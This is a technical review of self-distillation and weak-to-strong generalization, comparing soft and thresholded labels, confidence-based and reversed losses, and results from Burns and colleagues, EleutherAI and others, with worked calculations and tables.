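In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) compared soft and thresholded labels. Their inputs form two overlapping clouds, one per class, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. They calculated the error of linear classifiers with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't rigorous, but the results agreed closely with their simulations. For each noise level and amount of data, they chose the penalties and the temperature that gave the student the lowest error.

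Thresholding is the limit of a very low temperature, so soft labels with the best temperature can't do worse than hard labels. In most conditions they did little better. Both kinds of label brought large gains with a lot of noise and plenty of data. Soft labels had a clear advantage with little noise or little data, but the gains there were small. When none of the labels were wrong, a squared-loss version of the model improved by less than 0.4 points. Takanami and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing label noise, and little from the extra information in the probabilities.

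Thresholded labels had no effect in the worked example because all the inputs of a class were alike, so the supervisor repeated either all of the wrong labels or none. When the classes form overlapping clouds, the supervisor can override wrong labels deep inside a cloud and repeat those near the edge. Takanami and colleagues also chose the supervisor's penalty to suit the student, so the supervisor could memorise fewer wrong labels.

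Repeated rounds helped most with a moderate amount of data, because the supervisor could not identify the wrong labels when it had too little data and had few mistakes left to fix when it had a lot. Too many rounds were harmful. With a very strong penalty and few examples relative to the spread of the clouds, the student's accuracy fell to chance as the number of rounds grew without limit.

They checked these predictions on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped and only the last layer trained. At moderate sizes, self-distillation reduced the error by about 5 points with features from a ResNet-18, and thresholded labels also helped substantially. They chose the settings using the test images, so someone without correct labels should expect smaller gains.

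Takanami and colleagues found that the soft labels that produced the best student were consistently closer to 0 or 1 than the predictions of the best model trained directly on the noisy data. They compared the two on several randomly chosen photographs.

Label noise is one possible explanation. When 40% of the labels are flipped, only 60% of the photographs that clearly show cats are labelled "cat". A supervisor that matches these frequencies will give "cat" a probability of 0.6, although the true probability is close to 1. A temperature of 0.25 would raise the label to 0.84. Full thresholding would raise it to 1, but it would also raise a 0.51 to 1 on a photograph that really is ambiguous. The best amount of sharpening therefore depends on how far the noise has pushed the supervisor's probabilities towards one half and how many of its top answers are wrong.

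### Mixing the two models' predictions

The student does not have to replace its supervisor. Dang and colleagues combine their predictions as

(1 − w) × supervisor + w × student,

where the weight w can be negative or greater than 1. They study a supervisor that gives thresholded labels on fresh inputs and is wrong equally often in both classes. The student trains on those labels, under the same assumption about similar inputs as before.

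The numbers from the worked example apply here too. If the supervisor is wrong on 40% of the inputs, a student trained on its answers may assign the right answer a probability of 0.71 where the supervisor was right and 0.41 where it was wrong, so the student repeats every mistake. With w = 1.43, the mixture assigns the right answer 0.59 in both cases, so it is right on every input. The same is true for any weight between about 1.22 and 1.72.

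A weight above 1 subtracts some of the supervisor's answer from the student's. A weight of 1.43 exactly cancels the effect of each input's own label on the student and leaves the evidence from the other inputs in its class. Dang and colleagues prove that some weight gives perfect accuracy for any error rate below 50%, even in the range where the student alone is no better than its supervisor.

Das and Sanghavi found a similar effect with "anti-learning", their term for giving the original labels a negative weight in the student's loss. On Caltech-256, with half of the labels wrong and features from VGG-16, the student's gain was 2.0 points when it trained only on the supervisor's labels. The gain was 5.9 points when those labels had a weight of 3.5 and the original labels had a weight of −2.5.

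Dang and colleagues also prove that when most of the labels are wrong, mixing two successive students that are both wrong on every example can reach perfect accuracy. Suppose the first student gives the right answer a probability of 0.41 and the second gives it 0.419, which is still below one half. A weight above 10 on the second student raises the mixture's probability above one half and so reverses every answer. This helps only someone who knows that most of the answers are wrong. For regression, Dang and colleagues show that the best weight cannot be determined from unlabelled data but can be determined from a small set of correct labels.

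They used such a set in their CIFAR-100 tests, where 20% of the labels were wrong and came from similar classes. The students learned from soft labels.

| Penalty on large weights | Supervisor | Student | Mixture | Weight on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.0003) | 52.9% | 53.8% | 54.9% | 4.1 |
| Moderate (0.01) | 54.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.9 |
| Strong (0.1) | 57.7% | 47.3% | 59.0% | −17.8 |

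With the weak penalty, the student had moved only slightly away from its supervisor, and the best mixture went about four times as far in the same direction. With the strong penalty, averaging had gone too far, and the best mixture moved in the opposite direction. Mixing helped almost not at all where the student was already good.

### Why the results differ

In the same table, the best supervisor scored 57.7% and the best student 57.3%, so on this dataset a stronger regularisation penalty helped as much as self-distillation. Both reduce the influence of individual labels. Das and Sanghavi prove that in linear regression, the best self-distillation sometimes beats the best penalty and sometimes only equals it. Their experiments used one fixed penalty for both models, so a better-tuned supervisor might have achieved part of the student's gain.

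Noise and sample size determine which of its training labels the supervisor reproduces. If it reproduces every wrong label, its hard labels add nothing to the training labels, and only its probabilities show which labels conflict with those of similar inputs. If it corrects many of them, its hard labels are already a cleaner dataset, and the student can learn from them without the probabilities.

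It also matters whether the student is trained on the supervisor's training inputs or on fresh ones. The soft-label theorems describe accuracy on the training inputs, and extend to new inputs on the grounds that the two accuracies converge with unlimited data. In the worked example they would differ, because a new input has no label in the supervisor's training data. The supervisor would give the right answer 0.59 on a new input, compared with 0.41 on a mislabelled training input. Much of the error the student corrects in that example comes from particular wrong labels the supervisor has memorized, and this error would not arise on fresh inputs.

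On fresh inputs, the supervisor's mistakes come instead from how the noise changed its general rule, so similar inputs are likely to share the same mistakes. Averaging over a group of inputs removes only the errors that differ within the group. Dang and colleagues note that a student with the original dataset can use the labels in it to correct a badly tuned supervisor. A student that has only the supervisor's predictions cannot always recover what the supervisor lost, however many fresh inputs it sees.

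Their setting is the closest of these to weak-to-strong training, where the student also gets only the supervisor's predictions on fresh inputs. Agreement-based retraining does not carry over directly, because a fresh input has no second label to compare with the supervisor's. Weak-to-strong training also differs from their setting in two ways. A strong student brings better features, so it may group inputs in ways the supervisor could not. A weak supervisor usually learns from correct labels, so its mistakes come from limited ability and may follow patterns that a student can imitate. The theorems for classification instead assume that wrong labels are unrelated to anything else about the input.

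## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and their choice of labels

A weak model's mistakes tend to fall on questions that it finds hard or consistently misreads. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed the weak-to-strong setup to study how strong students learn from labels that contain such mistakes. Their supervisors and students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but most later studies have kept the design.

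### Three tasks, two label forms

The team converted 22 public language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. Each multiple-choice question became several questions of the form "is this answer correct?" The supervisor learned from correct labels on half of each dataset, then gave the other half soft labels, which were its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

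The second task was reward modelling. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to give replies that people prefer. Each example had two replies and a record of which one a person had chosen. The supervisor scored both, and a logistic function turned the difference between the scores into a probability, so these labels were soft too. If the replies scored 0.4 and 1.2, the label gave the second reply a 0.69 probability of being better.

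For chess puzzles, the supervisor read the moves played so far and wrote the next one, always choosing the most probable token. The student's labels contained only these chosen moves, not the supervisor's probabilities, so they were hard labels.

| Task | Label form | Passes through the data | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Soft | 2, with early stopping | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
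| Chess puzzles | Thresholded | 5 | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps between the models |
| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but usually fell well short of models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes that shortfall as persistent. PGR rose with student size on the language benchmarks but fell on chess, where some large students of very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

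The table can't show which form of label is better. Soft labels produced both the best and the worst results, and the tasks also differ in the number of possible answers, the length of training and how much the students already knew from pretraining. Any of these differences could matter more than the labels.

Two of the team's other results support this. On chess, they trained two models of intermediate size, each on the previous model's moves, before training the largest. This raised PGR, especially for large students, although the labels were thresholded at every step. On reward modelling, they first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. When they also stopped training at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4. These students still learned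 from soft labels, so something other than label form had limited their PGR.

Chess might nonetheless be the task where thresholding does the most damage. A weak player could give a probability of 0.35 to a bad move and 0.30 to the winning one. Thresholding would drop the winning move from the label, whereas a soft label would keep it at 0.30. Rerunning the chess experiment with the supervisor's full probabilities would show whether this matters, but the team did not report such a run.

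### How many mistakes the students repeated

Agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75, at most 60 of those shared answers can be right. The student must therefore have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, and more if it got wrong any questions that the supervisor got right.

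Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because larger students have more capacity to fit the labels. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

Another possible reason is that larger models know more. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor got wrong, any student that answers wrongly agrees with the supervisor, and a large model would answer wrongly less often even if it had never seen the supervisor's labels. Suppose a small model misses 50% of these questions when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on weak labels, while a large model misses 25% and 60%. The large student repeats fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but the weak labels raised its error rate by 35 points and the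 small student's by only 30. Measuring how much a student learned from the supervisor's mistakes therefore requires comparing its error rate on these questions with that of the same model trained on correct labels.

Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on chess and reward modelling. On chess, this is weaker evidence of independence, because a student that rejects the supervisor's bad move can play a different bad move. With the weakest supervisors, larger students were about as accurate as smaller ones, so much of their extra disagreement did not lead to right answers.

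The students picked up many of the mistakes late in training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell, sometimes well before it had seen every example once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end, and by about 0.10 over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Someone who has only weak labels can't find that peak directly, because matching the supervisor more closely looks like progress.

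Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal features, even though the student did not always give those answers. On a subset of the benchmarks, the team compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's features while the model stays fixed. With correct labels, fine-tuning gave 82% accuracy and a probe gave 72%. A probe trained on correct labels after the student had been fine-tuned on weak ones reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Anyone with some correct labels might therefore use them at the end, to fit a new last layer.

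### Mistakes a student can reproduce

To find out how much the type of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they controlled. They recorded the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for each question in SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first k features. It trained on 10,000 examples and gave thresholded labels to another 13,000. The student was a linear classifier with all the features, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

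They compared three sets of labels:

- the supervisor's own answers, which the student could reproduce exactly
- correct answers with random flips, matched to the supervisor's accuracy
- the answers of a supervisor with 300 features, with random flips added

When trained on the supervisor's own answers, the student hardly improved on the supervisor, and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right. With random flips, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the labels had both kinds of error, the student came close to the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor before the flips. If that supervisor were wrong on 20% of questions and the team flipped 15% of its answers at random, 29% of the labels would be wrong. The student would still be wrong on only about 20% of questions, because it would filter out the random mistakes but keep the systematic ones.

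The first two sets of labels were equally accurate and contained no confidences at all, so the difference came entirely from where the mistakes fell. Soft labels would add a second influence, and a small calculation shows when each one decides the result. Take a group of inputs that a student can't tell apart, all with the true answer "yes". The supervisor gives 0.9 where it is right, and the student learns the average label. It answers "yes" to the whole group, overriding every mistake, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a limit:

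| Wrong labels | Student overrides them if they make up less than |
|---|---|
| Soft, 0.45 | 89% of the group |
| Soft, 0.02 | 45% of the group |
| Thresholded, 0 | 50% of the group |

Randomly flipping the labels on 30% of the inputs makes about 30% of the labels in every large group wrong, and the student still predicts the correct labels in all three cases. If the student can distinguish exactly those inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, they form a separate group in which every label is wrong, and the student reproduces all the errors, however low the supervisor's confidence. That confidence changes the outcome only between these extremes, when a group mixes right and wrong labels and roughly half or more are wrong.

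Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this idea for supervisors that either give a single answer or abstain. They assume that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, repeating a mistake means also getting some of those neighbours wrong, so the student fits the labels better by overriding the mistake.

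Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the rule, including its mistakes. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rule, because a review that uses "incredible" as an insult has a representation similar to those of other negative reviews. Both students get the same labels, so whether a mistake is easy to copy depends on the student as well as the supervisor.

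Burns and colleagues also tried artificial mistakes on full language models. They flipped correct labels until the set was only as accurate as a real supervisor's labels. They chose the flips at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a strong model trained on correct labels was least or most confident. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students copied the mistakes on long questions much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes, presumably because length is an easy feature to learn. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The real supervisor's labels were soft while the artificial ones were all 0 or 1, so the form of the labels, as well as the type of mistake, could account for differences between their results.

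In the most extreme version, the team added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could match the supervisor's answers by repeating that sentence. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. The team expects such imitation to matter more in future, because a model trained on large amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes far better than their students could predict a smaller model's.

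### No direct comparison so far

Isolating the effect of label form would require training the same student on soft and thresholded labels from the same weak supervisor. No published weak-to-strong study appears to have reported this comparison, which is odd given how little work it would take. Burns and colleagues released code that re-implements their setup for yes-or-no tasks, with settings that differ somewhat from the paper's. Running the comparison with that code would mainly require rounding the supervisor's probabilities before the student trains on them.

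The closest test comes from Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They made the labels softer instead of harder. For a yes-or-no question, they replaced the supervisor's probability p with

0.5 + α(p − 0.5),

which moves every label towards 0.5 without changing its top answer. At α = 0.1, a right label of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a wrong one of 0.45 becomes 0.495. With ordinary cross-entropy, the student's accuracy fell rapidly as α shrank. (A different loss, reverse cross-entropy, kept accuracy high even at α = 0.001.)

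With unlimited training, the softened labels should lead to the same answers as the originals. But at α = 0.001, a student that outputs 0.5 for everything already has almost the lowest possible loss, and one or two passes through a few thousand examples give it little chance to learn the tiny differences that remain between labels. Very soft labels therefore make the student slower to learn right answers as well as wrong ones.

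This doesn't show how thresholding would compare, because α weakens all the labels by the same factor. The right label at 0.9 is eight times as far from 0.5 as the wrong one at 0.45, both before and after this weakening. Thresholding would put both equally far from 0.5, which should make low-confidence mistakes harder for the student to override.

Other weak-to-strong studies changed different parts of the setup. EleutherAI used soft labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B to train Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The group then varied the loss, relabelled the data with the student's own predictions and tried several kinds of probe, but reported no runs with thresholded labels. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks to test whether similarity between student and supervisor predicts the gain.

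EleutherAI also measured performance with ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. ROC AUC depends on how a model orders the examples, and thresholding the supervisor's scores into hard labels discards much of their ordering. A student trained on soft labels could therefore have a higher ROC AUC than one trained on hard labels even if both gave the same answers, so a fair test should report accuracy too.

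The language-benchmark experiments mostly use soft labels, while some of the theory assumes thresholded ones. Lang and colleagues' supervisors give answers without probabilities, and Oh and colleagues trained their student on the sign of the supervisor's output. Their results don't directly explain experiments in which the labels also convey the supervisor's uncertainty.

Outside the weak-to-strong setup, soft labels have tended to work better than hard ones. Cotter and colleagues found soft labels better in all four of their image experiments. In *UniGen* (2024), which trains sentiment classifiers on texts written by a language model, relabelling those texts with soft labels worked better than with hard ones.

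The students in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) were closer to strong students, since they were at least as large as their supervisors. A supervisor was trained on ImageNet and then labelled 300 million other photographs. The student learned from both sets, with distorted images and other noise to make the task harder. Soft and hard labels both worked well, and soft labels did slightly better when the photographs the supervisor labelled were unlike those in ImageNet.

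One plausible reason is that many of these photographs showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers kept images on which the supervisor's confidence was above 0.3, so they might have kept a photograph of something outside those classes because the supervisor gave "lakeside" a probability of 0.35. Thresholding would raise that probability to 1. However, the supervisor was accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the student also had over a million correct labels, so the result is weak evidence about a student that depends entirely on a weak supervisor.

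Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, give an argument against soft labels from weak supervisors. The supervisor's small probabilities may be mostly noise, and a student that matches the whole distribution would learn that noise too. This could apply to chess or generated text, but not to the yes-or-no benchmarks that provide most of the evidence.

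A good comparison would therefore include at least one task with many possible answers. It would report separately how often the student overrides the supervisor's low-confidence mistakes and its high-confidence ones, because any advantage of soft labels should appear mainly on the low-confidence mistakes. Thresholded labels usually produce larger gradients, so each label form would need its own learning rate and stopping point. Otherwise, one student could repeat more mistakes just because training had changed it more.

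### What each label form requires

Thresholded labels need only the supervisor's answers, while soft labels need its probabilities. If a commercial service doesn't supply the probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them for yes-or-no questions. A hundred samples estimate a probability near 0.5 to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), and 25 samples to within about 10. This precision is enough to distinguish a hesitant mistake from a confident one, but the repeated sampling multiplies the cost of labelling.

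Soft labels are harder to use for generated text because two models often split the same word into different tokens. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works around this by matching whole words. Suppose the supervisor writes "hello" as two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, so the word has a probability of 0.72. If the student splits the word differently, the method gives the student's tokens probabilities that multiply to about 0.72, such as 0.88 and 0.82, with the lower value going to the token the student is less sure of. The probabilities of all other tokens come from the student's own predictions, scaled to fit. The resulting label is soft, but it includes the supervisor's confidence only in the word it chose, not in its second choice.

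It makes sense to check the supervisor's calibration on held-out questions with known answers before relying on its soft labels. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but their supervisors had trained on thousands of correct labels for the same task. A supervisor working on unfamiliar questions may be much less well calibrated.

The calibration check should focus on the supervisor's confident answers. Out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.98, about two should be wrong. If 20 are wrong, soft labels will pass on those mistakes at almost full strength. A higher temperature would lower the average confidence to 0.8, but it would weaken the 80 right labels along with the 20 wrong ones. Ideally, the check would also test each kind of question separately, because a supervisor can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some kinds.

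With enough known answers, it is simpler to train one student on soft labels and another on hard labels, then compare their accuracy. Suppose exactly one student is right on 100 of 1,000 test questions. If one student gets 60 of those 100 right and the other gets 40, their accuracy differs by two percentage points, about two standard errors. Detecting a smaller difference would take more questions or several training runs. Known answers can also be hard to get. EleutherAI notes that confirming whether a strong model has generalised as intended takes a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision, and such a signal is scarce in the cases that weak-to-strong training is meant for.

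Human supervisors usually give hard labels. A person comparing two replies picks one, and the dataset doesn't record whether the choice was obvious or nearly arbitrary. In the reward-modelling experiment, a small model learned from such choices, and its predictions became the soft labels. Those probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the people who made the choices.

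One remedy is to ask people for more than one answer. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) finds that adding the most probable other class to a hard label improves classifiers, even when that class always gets the same share of the probability. If an annotator chose "cat" and named "fox" as the next most likely answer, the label might be 0.8 cat and 0.2 fox. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) tested more detailed labels on small photographs in ten classes. Recording people's uncertainty over three or four classes instead of two helped little on test images close to the training data, but seemed to help on less similar ones. A yes-or-no question has only one other answer, so the annotator would have to give a confidence instead.

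Another remedy is to ask several people. Training averages their answers as it does sampled labels, so three votes for "yes" and two for "no" act as a soft label of 0.6. Cui and colleagues used five weak models in place of people with different opinions. On SciQ, single supervisors gave an average PGR of 0.52, and training on the labels of all five gave 0.64. The models agreed with each other on roughly 75% of questions, so they often made mistakes on different questions. People who share a misconception would all give the same wrong answer, so the averaged label would be wrong with high confidence.

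## Loss functions that let a student keep its own answer

The students described so far avoided their supervisors' mistakes only as a side effect of training, because it ended early or because labels on similar inputs outweighed the wrong one. The loss can also be changed so that a strong student's own answer counts against a different label from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues did this with their auxiliary confidence loss.

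### A label that includes the student's answer

The loss adds a second cross-entropy term to the usual one. The usual term compares the student's output with the weak label p, and the added term compares it with the student's own current answer, thresholded to 0 or 1. If the added term has weight a and the usual one has weight 1 − a, the sum is the same as ordinary cross-entropy against a single mixed label:

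target = (1 − a)p + a × (student's answer).

At each step, the student moves towards this target, and the next step uses its new answer.

Suppose the true answer is "yes", scored as 1, the supervisor's label p is below one half, and the student already answers "yes". The target is then (1 − a)p + a, and the student keeps its right answer if

(1 − a)p + a > 0.5.

Rearranging this gives the condition that p must be above (0.5 − a)/(1 − a). In the opposite case, the student wrongly answers "no" and the label is right. The student's own answer adds 0, so the target is (1 − a)p, and the label corrects the student only if p is above 0.5/(1 − a).

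| Weight a | A right student keeps its answer against | A wrong student gives way to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no wrong label | every right label |
| 0.25 | wrong labels above 0.33 | right labels above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | every wrong label above 0 | no right label |
| 0.75 | every wrong label | no right label |

When the student's own correct "yes" has a weight of 0.25, a hesitant supervisor mistake of 0.45 gives a target of 0.59, so the student stays right. A confident mistake of 0.02 gives a target of 0.27 and a thresholded 0 gives 0.25, and both overturn the right answer. Once the student's prediction falls below 0.5, its own answer also becomes "no", and the target falls further. At a weight of 0.5, a thresholded mistake gives a target of 0.5, a tie, while a soft 0.02 gives 0.51, which barely keeps the student right. At a weight of 0.75, the target can't fall below 0.75, so whether the label is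 soft or hard no longer affects the answer.

As the last column shows, the loss preserves the student's mistakes as strongly as its right answers, because the formula is the same whether the student is right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the loss helps only if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements where the loss lets it keep its answer.

These conditions apply to a student that can change its answer to one question without affecting its other answers. A student that can't tell a group of inputs apart learns their average label, which replaces p in the conditions. If right labels are 0.9 and wrong ones are 0.02, a student that already answers "yes" can keep that answer when up to 45% of the group's labels are wrong. A weight of 0.25 raises this limit to 64%. With thresholded labels, the same weight raises the limit from 50% to 67%.

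### When the student's answer starts to count

A student that kept every answer from the start would learn nothing from its supervisor, and before fine-tuning those answers may be little better than guesses. Burns and colleagues therefore raised the weight on the student's own answers steadily from 0 during the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a maximum of 0.75, the combined training target favors a student's right answer after about 2% of training if the supervisor gives that answer a probability of 0.45, and after about 13% if the supervisor gives it 0.02 or a thresholded 0. On this calculation, the supervisor's confidence in its mistakes matters mainly while the weight is still rising.

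The calculation puts the cut between "yes" and "no" at one half. Burns and colleagues moved the cut so that exactly half of the questions in each batch counted as "yes", because their datasets had equal numbers of both answers. This stops a student that leans towards "yes" from reinforcing that answer on every question. But it can also count a correct "yes" as "no", for example if the student gives a question 0.6 and the middle value in the batch is 0.7. Moving the cut made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets but helped significantly in a few. The method requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

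### Large gains for large gaps

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, students recovered almost all of the gap even with the weakest supervisors. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also failed to help, or hurt performance, on some datasets where the gap between the models was small, or where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

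This is what we would expect from the override condition. When a student and its supervisor disagree, a much stronger student is usually right, but one of similar strength is right only slightly more often than it is wrong.

The confidence loss lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, students agreed with the true answers more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. Training too long also did less harm with this loss. For large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

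EleutherAI tested the loss at a weight of 0.5 with its 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and 8-billion-parameter student. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in a t-test and 0.079 in a rank test). If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1% of the time. The rank test gives a weaker result because the five declines were larger than most of the improvements. EleutherAI also estimated which of Burns and colleagues' models were comparable to its own, and found that the loss had made little difference for those models either. The replication therefore doesn't contradict the large gain, which came from a much wider gap between supervisor and student.

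### Other ways to reward confidence

Thresholding the student's answer is important. EleutherAI also tried mixing in the student's own probability without thresholding it, which amounts to a penalty on the student's uncertainty. At equal weights, this penalty slows the student's movement toward a wrong label but never stops it. The penalty pushes a student at 0.95 away from one half, but that push shrinks to zero as the student approaches one half, where the loss still pushes it toward the wrong label. Burns and colleagues found that similar penalties helped when they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, but generally did less well than the thresholded version in full fine-tuning.

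Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the label gives it 0.45, the products are 0.36 for "yes" and 0.11 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.77. If the label gives "yes" 0.02, the target is 0.08. A hesitant mistake therefore has about a tenth of its usual effect on the student, while a confident one keeps most of its effect. In early tests, this method did better than ordinary training on two language tasks, but not better than the main confidence loss. They suggest that it might suit generated text, since it doesn't need a threshold that depends on the rest of the batch.

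Another option is to skip questions the student is already confident about. EleutherAI trained only on examples where the student's confidence was below the median confidence of the weak labels. This was not convincingly better than cross-entropy either.

### A weight that changes with each input

A single weight treats a student's guesses and its firm answers alike. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed an adaptive confidence loss for image classifiers, which computes a separate weight for every image. Their formula, as printed, simplifies to

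weight on the student's answer = s / (s + m),

where m is the student's probability for its own top class and s is its probability for the supervisor's top class. If the two models agree, s equals m and the weight is one half. If the student gives 0.9 to "fox" and 0.05 to the supervisor's "cat", its own answer gets a weight of only 0.05. The paper describes the weight as letting a strong student rely on its own predictions when it is confident, but the printed formula gives a confident dissenter less weight than a hesitant one.

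On a yes-or-no question where the models disagree, the weight on the student's own answer equals the student's probability for the supervisor's answer. This weight rises towards one half as the student becomes less confident, so the loss pulls harder towards the student's answer as the student gets closer to switching. Suppose the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, with a soft label that gives the right answer probability p. If training treats the weight as fixed at each step, the student's probability for the right answer settles at 1/(2 − p). That is 0.65 for a label of 0.45 but only 0.505 for a label of 0.02, and a label thresholded to 0 gives a tie. Ordinary training noise might be enough to change the student's answer when its probability is as close to one half as 0.505.

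The table gives test accuracy for students trained only on their supervisor's labels, with the true-label result for comparison.

| Dataset and models | Supervisor | Ordinary soft labels | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 to ResNet32×4 | 72.4% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
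| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ViT-B | 80.4% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| iNaturalist (species), ResNet-50 to ViT-B | 67.4% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |

Most of the improvement over the supervisor came from ordinary soft labels. The adaptive weight scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than the fixed one and needed less tuning. The fixed weight helped most in the first row, where the gap between the models was widest. When the students in that row trained on the true labels, adding the supervisor's ordinary soft labels lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.6%, while the two confidence losses raised it to 80.8% and 81.0%.

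In these tests, the supervisor and student worked on the same kind of images. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had supervisors label images unlike those they had learned from. With ordinary training on blurred or otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of corruption. Their method uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one during the student's training, based partly on the student's current predictions. Training starts with images on which all the supervisors agree, to keep the student from simply choosing the supervisor closest to its untrained guesses. On unfamiliar images, the method beat both confidence losses and improved on the best alternative by 55%. Jeon and colleagues could not apply either confidence loss to their preference task,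 where the student generates text, because the two models' outputs do not correspond.

### Reversing the loss

Another way to protect a confident student is to swap the roles of the label and the student in the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each answer by the label's probability. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability instead:

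reverse KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Its slope with respect to q is logit q − logit p, where logit q means log(q/(1 − q)). Multiplying by q(1 − q) gives the pull on the student's logit:

q(1 − q)(logit q − logit p).

The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit is q − p, where q is the probability the student gives an answer and p is the probability the label gives it. If the student gives the right answer 0.95 and the wrong label gives it 0.1, the gradient is 0.85 for cross-entropy and 0.24 for reverse KL. The reverse KL gradient is smaller because it includes the factor q(1 − q), which is small whenever the student is nearly certain.

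Xu and colleagues studied reverse cross-entropy, which they define as the sum of the student's probabilities times the negative logarithms of the label's probabilities. With two answers,

reverse cross-entropy = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

The slope of reverse cross-entropy with respect to q is −logit p, so the pull on the student's logit is −q(1 − q) logit p. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, so it also rewards confidence. The next table compares the downward pull of wrong labels on a confident student and on an undecided one. The two reversed losses pull equally on the undecided student.

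| Wrong label | Cross-entropy, student at 0.95 | Reverse KL, student at 0.95 | Reverse cross-entropy, student at 0.95 | Cross-entropy, student at 0.5 | Either reversed loss, student at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Thresholded, 0 | 0.95 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | infinite |

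The reversed losses push a student less toward the supervisor's label when the student is already confident, especially if the supervisor is unsure. But they push an undecided student harder toward a wrong label when the supervisor is confident in it. As with the confidence loss, a confidently wrong student is also slow to learn a correct label.

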